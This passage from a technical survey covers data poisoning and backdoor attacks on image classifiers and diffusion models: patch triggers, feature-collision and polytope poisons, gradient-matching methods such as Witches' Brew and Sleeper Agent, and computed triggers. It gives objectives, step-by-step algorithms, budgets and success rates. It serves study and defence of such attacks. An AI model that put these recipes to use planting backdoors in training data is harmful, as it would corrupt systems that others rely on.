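
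### Why a network learns the patch

In a stamped picture of a cat labelled "truck", everything except the patch is evidence for "cat". To lower its loss on this example, the network must raise its score for "truck", either by memorising this particular cat or by responding to the patch. A correction that ties the patch to "truck" also lowers the loss on every other poison, because they all have the same patch and label, whereas a correction that depends on the cat helps with only one image. Over many training steps the shared correction accumulates, and it barely raises the loss on clean images, which do not contain the patch.

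The trigger pattern is also easy to detect. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer of those networks became active only when the sticker was present.

Shallow networks and classifiers that are not neural networks can also learn a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, pasted a 3 × 3 white square into the bottom-right corner of images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 images each: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.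 The first two have one weight per pixel for each class, so they can learn this backdoor by giving the nine pixels in the square large weights towards the target class.

The experiment used poisoning budgets of 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the training set, and the attack's success rate was between 96.67 and 100 per cent in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and budget. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine at 20 per cent. The smallest budget, 400 images, was enough for near-total success, so the experiment does not show how few poisoned images are needed.

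A network can learn quite a narrow version of the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to below 50. Making its grey pixels darker also weakened the attack sharply, while making them brighter had no effect. The attacker can prepare for such changes by randomly shifting or resizing the stamped images before adding them to the training set. This is still a fixed procedure that needs no model.

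As in the two-number example, a trigger is harder to plant without false labels. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two clean-label attacks with the trigger on a tenth of the target class, and their success rates were only 48.18 and 1.78 per cent. It therefore poisoned half the class in its main tests.

### Budget, size, position and contrast

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic measurements, in *SoK*. They trained about 11,000 backdoored networks, most with a square patch and all with false labels. The squares were 4, 6 or 8 per cent of the image's width, in five positions and three colours. The researchers poisoned 0.5 to 2 per cent of the training data. The victim started from a network pre-trained on other images and retrained only part of it.

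Attack success rose with the poisoning budget, although the budget made little difference with the largest patches. Patch size had a larger effect. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poisoning, enlarging a black square from 6 to 8 per cent of the image width raised the success rate against a ResNet from 40 per cent to over 90.

The best position for the patch depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller patches worked better in a corner than in the middle, where the object interferes with them. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and whose objects are often off-centre, patches mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle. The best colour depended on the background. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image did little because the corner is already black, while a white one worked well.

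A less visible trigger needed more poisons. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, Abad and colleagues measured a success rate of 99 per cent for the patch and at most 59 per cent for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, WaNet's success rate reached only 12 per cent.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, compared two 3 × 3 pixel patches. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations, which here came from a simulated racing car. The network took a 96 × 96 pixel frame as input and picked one of five actions. The attacker pasted a patch into the top-left corner of some frames in which the driver accelerated, and left the recorded action unchanged. One patch was plain red, and the other was random noise centred on grey, drawn once and reused on every poisoned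 frame.

When the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the acceleration frames, or 2.31 per cent of all the data, the network accelerated in 96.45 per cent of test frames with the red patch and 80.35 per cent with the noise patch. Without any patch it accelerated in 30.80 per cent, so it would have accelerated in some of the patched frames anyway. The average driving score was almost the same in all three cases. The noise patch came close to full control once the attacker poisoned 20 to 25 per cent of the acceleration frames, so poisoning more frames can make up for low contrast.

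These attacks needed few poisons even though they were clean-label. The budget figures imply that the driver accelerates in almost half of all frames, and the right action in a frame is often less clear than whether a picture shows a truck. Both factors may make it easier for a patch to change the decision.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that the budget may matter more than patch size, while Abad and colleagues found the opposite. The two results are compatible if size matters only until the network can reliably detect the patch. In the racing experiment, a 3 × 3 red patch already gave close to the maximum control, and control stopped improving at about 5 × 5. In the larger study, many settings had small budgets and mostly frozen networks, and their results were far below the maximum, so a bigger patch could improve them a lot.

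Frozen layers help an attacker who can optimise poisons for them, but a fixed patch works only if the frozen features happen to respond to it. When Abad and colleagues froze all but the last layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero. It recovered when they let the last few layers train. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains the model from scratch.

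The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that retraining only a network's last layer makes poisoning harder with some patterns and easier with others. They repeated their attacks in this way on a different face network. The Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 poisons to reach an attack success rate of 92.70 per cent, whereas 230 had given 95.70 per cent on the network trained from scratch. The noise pattern became easier to implant, with 11 poisons giving 99.86 per cent. An attacker without access to the frozen network cannot tell beforehand whether a pattern will become harder or easier to implant.

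### What the attacker needs and what the experimenter chooses

A fixed trigger requires no surrogate model, gradients or particular target input. The attacker only has to get some examples stamped with the trigger into the training data, usually with false labels, and then include the trigger in an input to the trained model.

The timing of the trigger can matter a great deal in a task with many steps. Kalra and colleagues let the attacker show the red patch 100 times per drive. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited for frames in which the network was very sure of some action other than accelerating, as at a sharp bend, the average fell to −4,732. To time the patch this way, the attacker must read the network's output probabilities during the drive, which requires more access than planting the backdoor did.

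It is harder to say how well a typical fixed trigger works, because experimenters choose the patch, the budget and the labels themselves. Abad and colleagues listed the settings in earlier papers and found budgets from 0.5 to 50 per cent and patches from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. Recent papers vary as much. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) draws the budget for each backdoored network at random between 5 and 50 per cent, with a white corner patch as one of its triggers. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the experimenters instead set a target success rate of about 90 per cent and looked for the smallest budget that reached it.

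These choices are reasonable in studies that need working backdoors to examine, but they make the success rates a poor guide to how fixed triggers compare with optimised ones. When a white square already succeeds on every test image, an optimised trigger can only reduce the number of poisons or make them less visible. Optimisation could raise success rates more at the small budgets and patch sizes where Abad and colleagues recorded many failures.

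## Experiments with optimised poisons that need no trigger

In a triggerless attack, the target is an ordinary photograph that the attacker never touches, so the poisons and the target share no added pattern for the network to learn. The attacker has to find changes to other photographs that will make the trained network misclassify this one. The attacker can calculate these changes directly for a model as small as the two-number classifier, because the trained weight has a formula, and differentiating it gives the effect of each change to a poison. Attackers have used direct solutions of this kind against support vector machines and logistic regression.

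A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker would have to differentiate through every update in its training. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of updates at about 100,000 for its CIFAR-10 networks, and numerical errors grow with each step back through them. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) differentiated through 60 to 200 updates. Their attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks, and they concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms.

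Later attacks solve easier problems instead. They place poisons near the target in a network's feature space, differentiate through only two training updates, or imitate the effect of training on the target with a false label.

### Colliding with the target

Let φ(x) be the features that a network computes for an image x. In the feature-collision attack of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker picks a target z, such as a fish, and a base image b from the desired class, such as a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

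> ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers. The first term measures how far the poison's features are from the target's, the second measures how far its pixels are from the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to the dog's. A person will label the result a dog, but its features are almost the same as the fish's.

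Suppose the victim freezes the feature layers and retrains only the last one. The poison, labelled "dog", lies beside the target among the fish in feature space. To fit it, training has to turn the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side, which usually puts the target on that side too. The target is not in the training data, so training does not correct the mistake.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, with 900 dogs and 900 fish as training data. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poison each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack also succeeded every time under an ℓ∞ bound of only 2 steps out of 255. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57 per cent of the time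 on the same task.

These conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the feature layers exactly. The last layer also had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could always fit the poison.

The attack mostly stops working when the victim retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pre-trained weights. They call it end-to-end training, but this report calls it fine-tuning all layers. A single poisoned frog image, meant to make the network classify an airplane image as a frog, failed. The last layer's decision boundary hardly moved, whereas it had turned by 23 degrees on average when the earlier layers were frozen. Instead, the earlier layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. The poison had exploited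 a flaw in those layers, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired the flaw.

To keep the poisons and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base images and watermarked each with the target at 30 per cent opacity before optimising. The attack succeeded in about 60 per cent of 30 attempts to have a bird classified as a dog. Against airplanes, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time with random targets and 70 per cent with the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. In a further test on one airplane, the attack failed if any one of the watermark (the fixed rule), the variety of base images or the optimisation was left out. The watermark also makes the changes to the base image much more visible, since it can shift a colour value by up to 76 steps.

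### Surrounding the target

An attacker who does not have the victim's feature layers has to use surrogate networks, and a poison that collides with the target in one network may lie far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surround the target with several poisons. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to one, then any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" must label the target "ship" too.

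A linear classifier labels a point "ship" rather than "frog" when the ship score minus the frog score is positive. If the target is a weighted average of the poisons, its score difference is the same weighted average of theirs, so if the difference is positive for every poison, it is positive for the target. If the target is not such an average, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" but not the target.

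The possible averages form a solid shape called a convex polytope, with poisons at its corners. To bring the target inside it, the attacker chooses k poisons xⱼ and minimises

> Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(z) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(z)‖²

Here i indexes the surrogates and j indexes the poisons. The weights cᵢⱼ may differ between surrogates, so the target can lie in a different part of the polytope in each network. The division stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

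In the main experiment, the victim retrained the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of which were poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted one particular frog classified as a ship. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack for 50 frogs, using 18 surrogates of six architectures, and tested it on those six architectures and two others. Feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50 per cent, while the polytope attack's was close to or above 50 per cent on most networks.

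When the victim retrained all layers, the success rate fell to almost zero. Zhu and colleagues then formed a polytope at several depths of the network at once, which raised the success rate above 60 per cent on victims with the same architecture as a surrogate. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs more from the surrogates'.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that the objective reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so the target often ends up near the edge. Suppose the features are single numbers and the target is at 5. Poisons at 4.9 and 12 already enclose it, but a slight difference in the victim's features could leave it outside. Aghakhani and colleagues fix every weight at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons, so the objective is zero only when the poisons' average is exactly 5, which rules out 4.9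 and 12. They also tried nine sets of unequal weights, and the more even sets generally did better, which suggests that centring the target itself helps.

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation. With the last layer retrained, 4,000 rounds of optimisation took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for the older method. With all layers retrained, a slower variant of the new method took 98 minutes instead of 1,180 and raised the average success rate by 26.75 percentage points.

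Most of these tests used frogs and ships, which made the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. In a shorter run, the success rate was 47.25 per cent for that pair and 40.83 per cent on average over all 90 ordered pairs of classes. The success rate rose from 28 per cent with 3 poisons to 57.75 per cent with 10. Widening the pixel bound from 0.01 to 0.05 raised it from 4.5 to 40.43 per cent, but widening the bound further to 0.3 raised it only to 43.25 per cent. When the surrogates shared no training images with the victim's feature layers, both polytope methods succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

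### Looking two updates ahead

When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. Huang and colleagues therefore returned to the bilevel problem and shortened its inner level. They start from a partly trained surrogate with parameters θ₀ and take two ordinary training steps on data that include the poisons X:

> θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀, X)
>
> θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁, X)

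Here ∇ denotes a gradient and α is the step size. They then measure the attacker's loss at θ₂, which is low if the network gives the target the wrong label. Differentiating this loss back through both steps gives the effect of each pixel in X on the loss, and they adjust the pixels to lower it. Writing out training steps to differentiate through them is called unrolling.

Poisons computed on one surrogate fit that network at one point in its training, and fail on a newly initialised one. Huang and colleagues therefore use 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and average the attacker's loss across them. After every correction to the poisons, each surrogate trains for another epoch, which is one pass through the data. A surrogate that reaches the last stage starts again from new random values. The poisons therefore have to work both early and late in training, and from many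 starting points.

In the main experiment, the attacker could poison 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 500 images. The attacker could perturb each image within an ℓ∞ bound of 8 and also slightly remap its colours. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues computed poisons for ten targets and trained six victim models from scratch on each poisoned dataset. The success rate was between 40 and 90 per cent across three architectures and two pairs of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in this setting.

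They also repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. About 25 unwatermarked poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100 per cent success rate. The poisons' features were not close to the target's, so this attack does not depend on a collision.

Another test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training procedure. With a budget of 0.5 per cent, the attack succeeded on more than 15 per cent of 20 models.

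Unrolling also lets the attacker choose other goals, because any loss can serve as the outer one. Someone might alter photographs of themselves so that a face recogniser trained on those photographs later fails to identify them. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this by poisoning images of birds so that the model would misclassify another bird, and they did the same with airplanes. With a poison budget of 10 per cent, the attack succeeded on 100 per cent of the models for birds and 95 per cent for airplanes.

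The price is a great deal of training. Geiping and colleagues, who include all five authors of *MetaPoison*, counted the cost in *Witches' Brew*. Each round involves two unrolled steps and one clean update, and they double this for the extra work of differentiation. With 60 rounds and 24 surrogates, that makes 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs. They add 253 epochs to bring the surrogates to their starting stages, for a total of 8,893. (The starting stages run from 0 to 23 epochs, which add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916.)

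Huang and colleagues give a figure of about 6 GPU-hours for 500 poisons. This is compatible with 8,893 epochs, since it works out to about 2.4 seconds per epoch, which is plausible for a small network on small images. But for the much larger ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimate that the method would take over 500 GPU-days.

### Imitating a false label

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues avoid unrolling. They compute the gradient that training on the mislabelled otter would produce, then optimise noise for the dog images so that the images' combined gradient points in the same direction.

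Let g be the gradient for the target with its false label, and gᵢ the gradient for the i-th poison with its true label. The attacker minimises

> B(Δ, θ) = 1 − ⟨g, Σᵢ gᵢ⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖Σᵢ gᵢ‖)

The angle brackets mean that two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The gradients' lengths cancel out, which helps because they vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the distance between the gradients instead, the success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 91.25 to 61.25 per cent, although distance worked better on very narrow networks.

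The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its parameters θ fixed throughout.
2. Choose P training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for.
3. Give each image a random perturbation within the pixel bound.
4. Randomly shift and crop each perturbed image, and sometimes mirror it.
5. Compute B and correct the perturbations in the direction that lowers it.
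6. Cut back any colour change that exceeds the bound.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 250 corrections.
8. Start again from step 3 with new random perturbations, for eight runs in all, and keep the run with the lowest B.
9. Put the poisoned images into the dataset with their original labels.

Each correction involves only the poisoned images and requires no unrolled training.

Step 4 is included because victims commonly shift, crop and mirror their training images at random, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1 per cent and a bound of 16, poisons computed without this step succeeded every time against a victim who did not augment the data, but only 32.5 per cent of the time against one who did. Adding step 4 raised the second rate to 91.25 per cent. Geiping and colleagues found that the step worked as well as a large ensemble of surrogates and took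 much less computation.

A run can also end in a poor solution because of where it starts, so step 8 uses restarts. More restarts raised the success rate but took more computing time. Cutting the number of corrections from 250 to 50 lowered the success rate to 40 per cent.

Geiping and colleagues also compared the objectives, using a budget of 1 per cent and victims trained from scratch. They drew ten random combinations of target and classes and trained eight victims for each.

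| Method | Six-layer network, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.00% | 42.50% |

The feature-based objectives worked on the shallow network but almost never on the deeper one. The comparison with *MetaPoison* is less fair. Huang and colleagues had tuned their method for a bound of 8 with colour remapping, but Geiping and colleagues ran it on the six-layer network with a bound of 16 because it did worse at 32.

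### Why aligned gradients can be enough

*Witches' Brew* includes a proposition about why ordinary training on the poisoned data can achieve the attacker's goal. Let L be the victim's training loss and L_adv the loss on the target with its false label. The victim takes a step of size α, from θ to θ − α∇L(θ). Assume that ∇L_adv changes by at most K times the distance that the parameters move. Then

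> L_adv after the step ≤ L_adv before − α‖∇L_adv‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γ + α²K‖∇L‖²

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. The term with cos γ is the attacker's gain from the step, and the last term limits how much of it the curvature of the loss can cancel. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

> αK < cos γ · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L‖

(This ratio is inverted in the proposition, but the proof gives the version here.) If K is 1, the gradients have equal length, and the cosine is 0.1, any step size below 0.1 is small enough. So even a weak alignment can help the attacker at every step if the steps are small.

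By the proposition, ∇L_adv also shrinks to zero towards the end of training if L_adv cannot fall without limit and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number. The step sizes must also not shrink too quickly, or training could stall early. But a zero gradient does not guarantee that the attacker's loss is low.

The alignment is the hardest condition to meet. The attacker lowers B for one fixed set of parameters, but the proposition needs a positive cosine at nearly every point on the victim's path. The gradient in the proposition also comes from the whole training set, while B is computed only from the poisons, which are usually less than 1 per cent of that set. No theorem guarantees that lowering B is enough to meet the condition. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine while training a ResNet-18. On poisoned data it stayed positive on average throughout training, while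 on clean data it became negative after the first phase. The condition therefore seems attainable in practice, at least for this kind of network.

### Poisoning ImageNet

Gradient matching needs only one trained network, and trained ImageNet networks are free to download. Geiping and colleagues could therefore compute poisons for ImageNet in under four GPU-hours without training a classifier themselves. They then trained one victim from scratch on the poisoned data for each of ten random combinations of target and classes.

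The attack on the otter, with a budget of 0.1 per cent, changed no colour value by more than 8 steps. With the same bound and half the budget, the reported success rate against a ResNet-18 was 80 per cent. Since this is 8 successes in 10 trials, its standard error is nearly 13 percentage points.

A budget of 0.1 per cent of ImageNet amounts to about one whole class, because the dataset has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. All the poisons come from the class that the target should be mistaken for, so the attacker would have to alter nearly every labrador picture in the dataset, or about half of them at the smaller budget. Someone who leaves a few pictures online for a scraper to find is unlikely to control that many.

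The victim may also collect only some of the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70 per cent removed, it succeeded in three of five.

The attack needed a bound of 32 to have a measurable effect on Cloud AutoML, whose architecture the attackers did not know. In all five models trained on one poisoned version of ImageNet, the attacker's label was among the top five predictions for the target, but it came first in only one.

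### What an untouched target costs

These poisons have correct labels and only faint changes, and they work on an unaltered test photograph. To make them, the attacker needs a suitable surrogate model and some computing time. Gradient matching keeps the computing time low, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but success still depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim model.

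The success rates above date from 2018 to 2020 and come from convolutional image classifiers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list two bilevel attacks from 2024 that extend the approach, one to systems that predict trajectories and the other to feature extractors. Their survey classifies published attacks without re-running them, and calls for standardised benchmarks so that researchers can assess attacks consistently. It describes fixed-rule methods as often less effective for highly targeted attacks, but simple, efficient and widely applicable.

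The need to know the target in advance is harder to remove than the need for so much computation. A patch works on any number of later images, but each additional target uses up part of a computed poison's budget. Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1 per cent. The success rate was 90 per cent for one target, 65 per cent per target for two and 36.25 per cent for four. With 16 targets, even a budget of 4 per cent gave only 18.12 per cent, or about three misclassified photographs.

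The attacker can do better if the targets are views of one object. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with photographs of 14 cars on turntables, using the average features of several views as the target. With five views of a car and still only five poisons, the attack succeeded on 49.56 per cent of views it had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view. So an attacker who knows which car will appear doesn't need the exact photograph, but the poisons are specific to that car.

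## Experiments that keep the trigger and optimise the rest

An attacker can use optimisation and still have a trigger that works on inputs nobody chose in advance. The attacker keeps the patch at test time and can optimise, for example, noise for the patched training images, poisons that hide the patch altogether, or the patch's pattern. These attacks have the same goal as a plain patch backdoor, so they are fairer to compare with it than *Witches' Brew* is.

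### True labels

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry first showed why false labels are risky for the attacker. They hid 100 patched and relabelled images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, all visibly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poison on average.

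An attacker can avoid this by patching only images that already belong to the target class, but the patch then has little effect. Turner and colleagues tested this with a 3 × 3 black and white pattern in one corner. They trained a ResNet from scratch, with each of the ten classes in turn as the target. Even with 1,250 patched images, a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent for only one class. As in the two-number example, the network can already predict the labels from the content of the images, so training does little to make it rely on the patch.

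Their solution is to make the content less helpful before adding the patch. For an image x with true label y, the attacker takes a surrogate with fixed parameters θ and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

> maximise L(F(x′; θ), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Unlike ordinary training, this procedure changes the image rather than the network, and it raises the loss instead of lowering it. The attacker then pastes the patch on x′ and keeps the label y. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as the overall length of the change across all 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly, that would be about 5.4 steps out of 255 per value, although the noise may concentrate in some places. The attack worked better with larger values of ε, but the labels began to look wrong.

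| Recipe | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and false label | 75 | Very high |
| Patch, true label | 1,250 | Above 50% for one class in ten |
| Patch and computed noise, true label | 75 | Above 50% for five classes in ten |

The noise achieved more than the patch alone, with about a seventeenth as many poisons. It did not outperform the patch combined with false labels, so it does not reduce the number of poisons needed by an attacker who controls the labels.

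Turner and colleagues also checked that the network was relying on the patch by tracking the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images throughout training. The loss was no higher than on clean images while the patch was present, but it stayed high when they removed the patch from the same images. In an extreme test, they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then misclassified every clean image of that class, because it had learned to recognise the class only by the patch.

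Turner and colleagues got some of the benefit without a network by blending each training image, pixel by pixel, with a photograph from another class before adding the patch. This fixed rule worked better than the patch alone but less well than mixing the images inside a generative network, and computed noise worked better than either. Random noise also helped in small amounts but weakened the attack in large ones. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise wipes out the image's content, so the classifier only has to learn a weak link between the patch and the label. That link fails at test time, when the patched image contains a clear object. Computed noise instead adds features of a wrong class, so the classifier has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them.

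The patch's position can matter as much as the noise. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images, a patch in one corner became almost useless, even on images with computed noise. Turner and colleagues then placed mirrored copies in all four corners, and with this change flipping and cropping raised the success rate. They also tried a much fainter pattern, which shifted colour values by only 16 steps instead of replacing them. With this pattern, 75 poisons were too few, but 300 worked. Showing the pattern at full strength at test time greatly improved the attack, which succeeded almost always in every case where the faint version had worked more than 20 per cent of the time.

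### A patch that never appears in training

Even a faint patch is present in the training images, where an inspector might find it. The hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) avoids this with a feature collision. To make patched cats pass as dogs, the attacker starts from a correctly labelled dog b and a cat s with the patch p on it, and looks for the image x that solves

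> minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(s + p)‖² subject to an ℓ∞ bound on x − b

The collision is meant to carry over to patched cat images the attacker has never seen, but it has the same weakness as other feature collisions. According to *Sleeper Agent*, the method works only for hand-picked pairs of classes, and only if the victim's feature layers are frozen and known to the attacker. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was between 3.5 and 5 per cent on three architectures.

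*Sleeper Agent* replaces the collision with gradient matching, as in *Witches' Brew*, but imitates the average gradient of many images instead of the gradient of one mislabelled photograph. It adds noise to images of the target class to imitate the gradient of patched images from a source class, all with the attacker's false label. Its patch is meant to work only on images from that source class, while a plain patch backdoor usually works on images from any class.

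In the main experiment, the trigger was a colourful 8 × 8 patch, and no colour value in the poisons changed by more than 16 steps. With 500 poisons, 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85.27 per cent on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. It was 72.92 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 75.15 per cent on VGG11, each with a surrogate of the same architecture as the victim. Clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Success ranged from very little to almost total, depending on the pair of classes.

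| Poisons | Success rate on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24.71% |
| 100 | 49.76% |
| 250 | 72.48% |
| 400 | 81.44% |
| 500 | 85.27% |

In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, the visible patch with false labels needed only about 75 poisons, even though it had to work on nine classes rather than one. The training set-ups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but hiding the patch seems to require several times as many poisons. A tighter pixel bound makes the attack harder still. When the bound fell from 16 to 8 steps, 500 poisons succeeded only 37.32 per cent of the time.

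On ImageNet, the attack poisoned 0.05 per cent of the training images and succeeded 44 per cent of the time on a ResNet-18 and 41 per cent on MobileNetV2. With half as many poisoned images, it succeeded 27.33 per cent of the time on the ResNet-18. The poisoned networks' clean accuracy was 1.9 and 3.3 percentage points lower, respectively, than that of the clean networks. However, the attack started from downloaded networks, and if the clean figures come from those, differences in training rather than the poisons may explain some of the gap.

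### Choosing the images and updating the surrogate

Gradient matching alone did not produce these rates. Two additions did much of the work.

The first is the choice of which images to poison. *Sleeper Agent* computes the gradient of every image in the target class on the clean surrogate and poisons the images with the largest gradients. The size of a poison's gradient limits how much it can change the network, and an image that the network already classifies with confidence has a gradient close to zero.

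The other addition is to retrain the surrogate periodically. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker makes 250 corrections to the noise and retrains the surrogate on the current poisons after every 50, except the last 50.

| Set-up, 500 poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
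| Random positions and chosen images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and chosen images | 85.27% |

Choosing which images to poison raised the success rate slightly more than retraining did, and it takes far less computation: one trained network and one gradient per image. Retraining four times for 40 epochs each brings the total to 200 epochs per surrogate, compared with the nearly 9,000 that *MetaPoison* needs. On ImageNet, retraining twice raised the success rate from 22 to 44 per cent.

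Picking hard images might also help an attacker who uses a plain patch instead of computed noise because, by the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, a network should rely more on a patch when it finds the image underneath hard to classify. With either method, the attacker needs a large pool to choose from, since someone who controls only a few hundred pictures of the target class has to use nearly all of them.

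The poisons don't all have to come from the target class either. When the attacker chose the images with the longest gradients from every class, the attack succeeded 41.90 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoning and 66.51 per cent with 3 per cent. An attacker without enough images of the target class can therefore compensate by poisoning a larger share of the data.

### A comparison that handicaps the patch

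In its main comparison, *Sleeper Agent* reports an average success rate of 80.47 per cent for its attack over three architectures, against 3.66 per cent for the method of Turner and colleagues. Both attacks used 500 poisons and a bound of 16 steps, and the victim models were trained from scratch.

This result may overstate optimisation's advantage, because the bound ruled out the visible patch that the older method was designed around. The experimenters had to reduce the opacity of the method's perturbations until they fitted. Turner and colleagues had got good results from a pattern of only 16 steps, with 300 poisons and the victim augmenting the data. They repeated the pattern in four corners and showed it at full strength at test time. Their noise had no limit on single pixels, so their poisons might not have met the bound either. Even so, their results were so far from 3.66 per cent that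 a better-tuned faint patch might have done considerably better.

The comparison supports the claim that gradient matching succeeds under a tight ℓ∞ bound where two earlier clean-label backdoors, run in this way, fail. It also includes no fully visible patch, so it cannot show that a hidden trigger works better than a visible one.

### Fewer poisons from a computed trigger

All the attacks so far use a trigger chosen in advance. *Sleeper Agent* did almost as well, at 82.05 per cent, when each run used a different random patch. Other attackers compute the trigger and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

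*Narcissus*, with its computed trigger and true labels, was an early attack of this kind. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) write in *PASTA* that the attacker needs samples of the target class and data from outside the victim's distribution. They class it as a single-level problem because the attacker optimises the trigger without solving an inner training problem at the same time. This is much simpler than the bilevel problem, but the trigger is only as good as the surrogate model's representation of the target class.

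More recently, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, measured how many fewer poisons an attack needs with such a trigger. They attacked all 1,000 classes of ImageNet at once, with a separate trigger for each. Poisoning each class in the ordinary way would take far too many images, so they built on an earlier attack called Univ. It gives similar classes similar triggers, so that poisons for one class also strengthen the backdoors of classes similar to it.

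Univ already uses a network's features to give each class a binary code, and a hand-written rule turns the code into a visible pattern that the attacker blends into the image. Lin and colleagues keep the codes but replace the hand-written rule with a second network. They train it to produce noise for each class that stays below a visibility limit and causes a public ResNet-18 to assign images with the noise to the attacker's class. Both attacks change the labels.

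Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Here the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, and the backdoor makes the model produce one fixed picture, a fedora hat in the main tests. If n is random noise, h the picture of the hat and δ the trigger, the attacker chooses δ to minimise the average of

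> ‖a(t)h + b(t)n − M(n + δ, t)‖²

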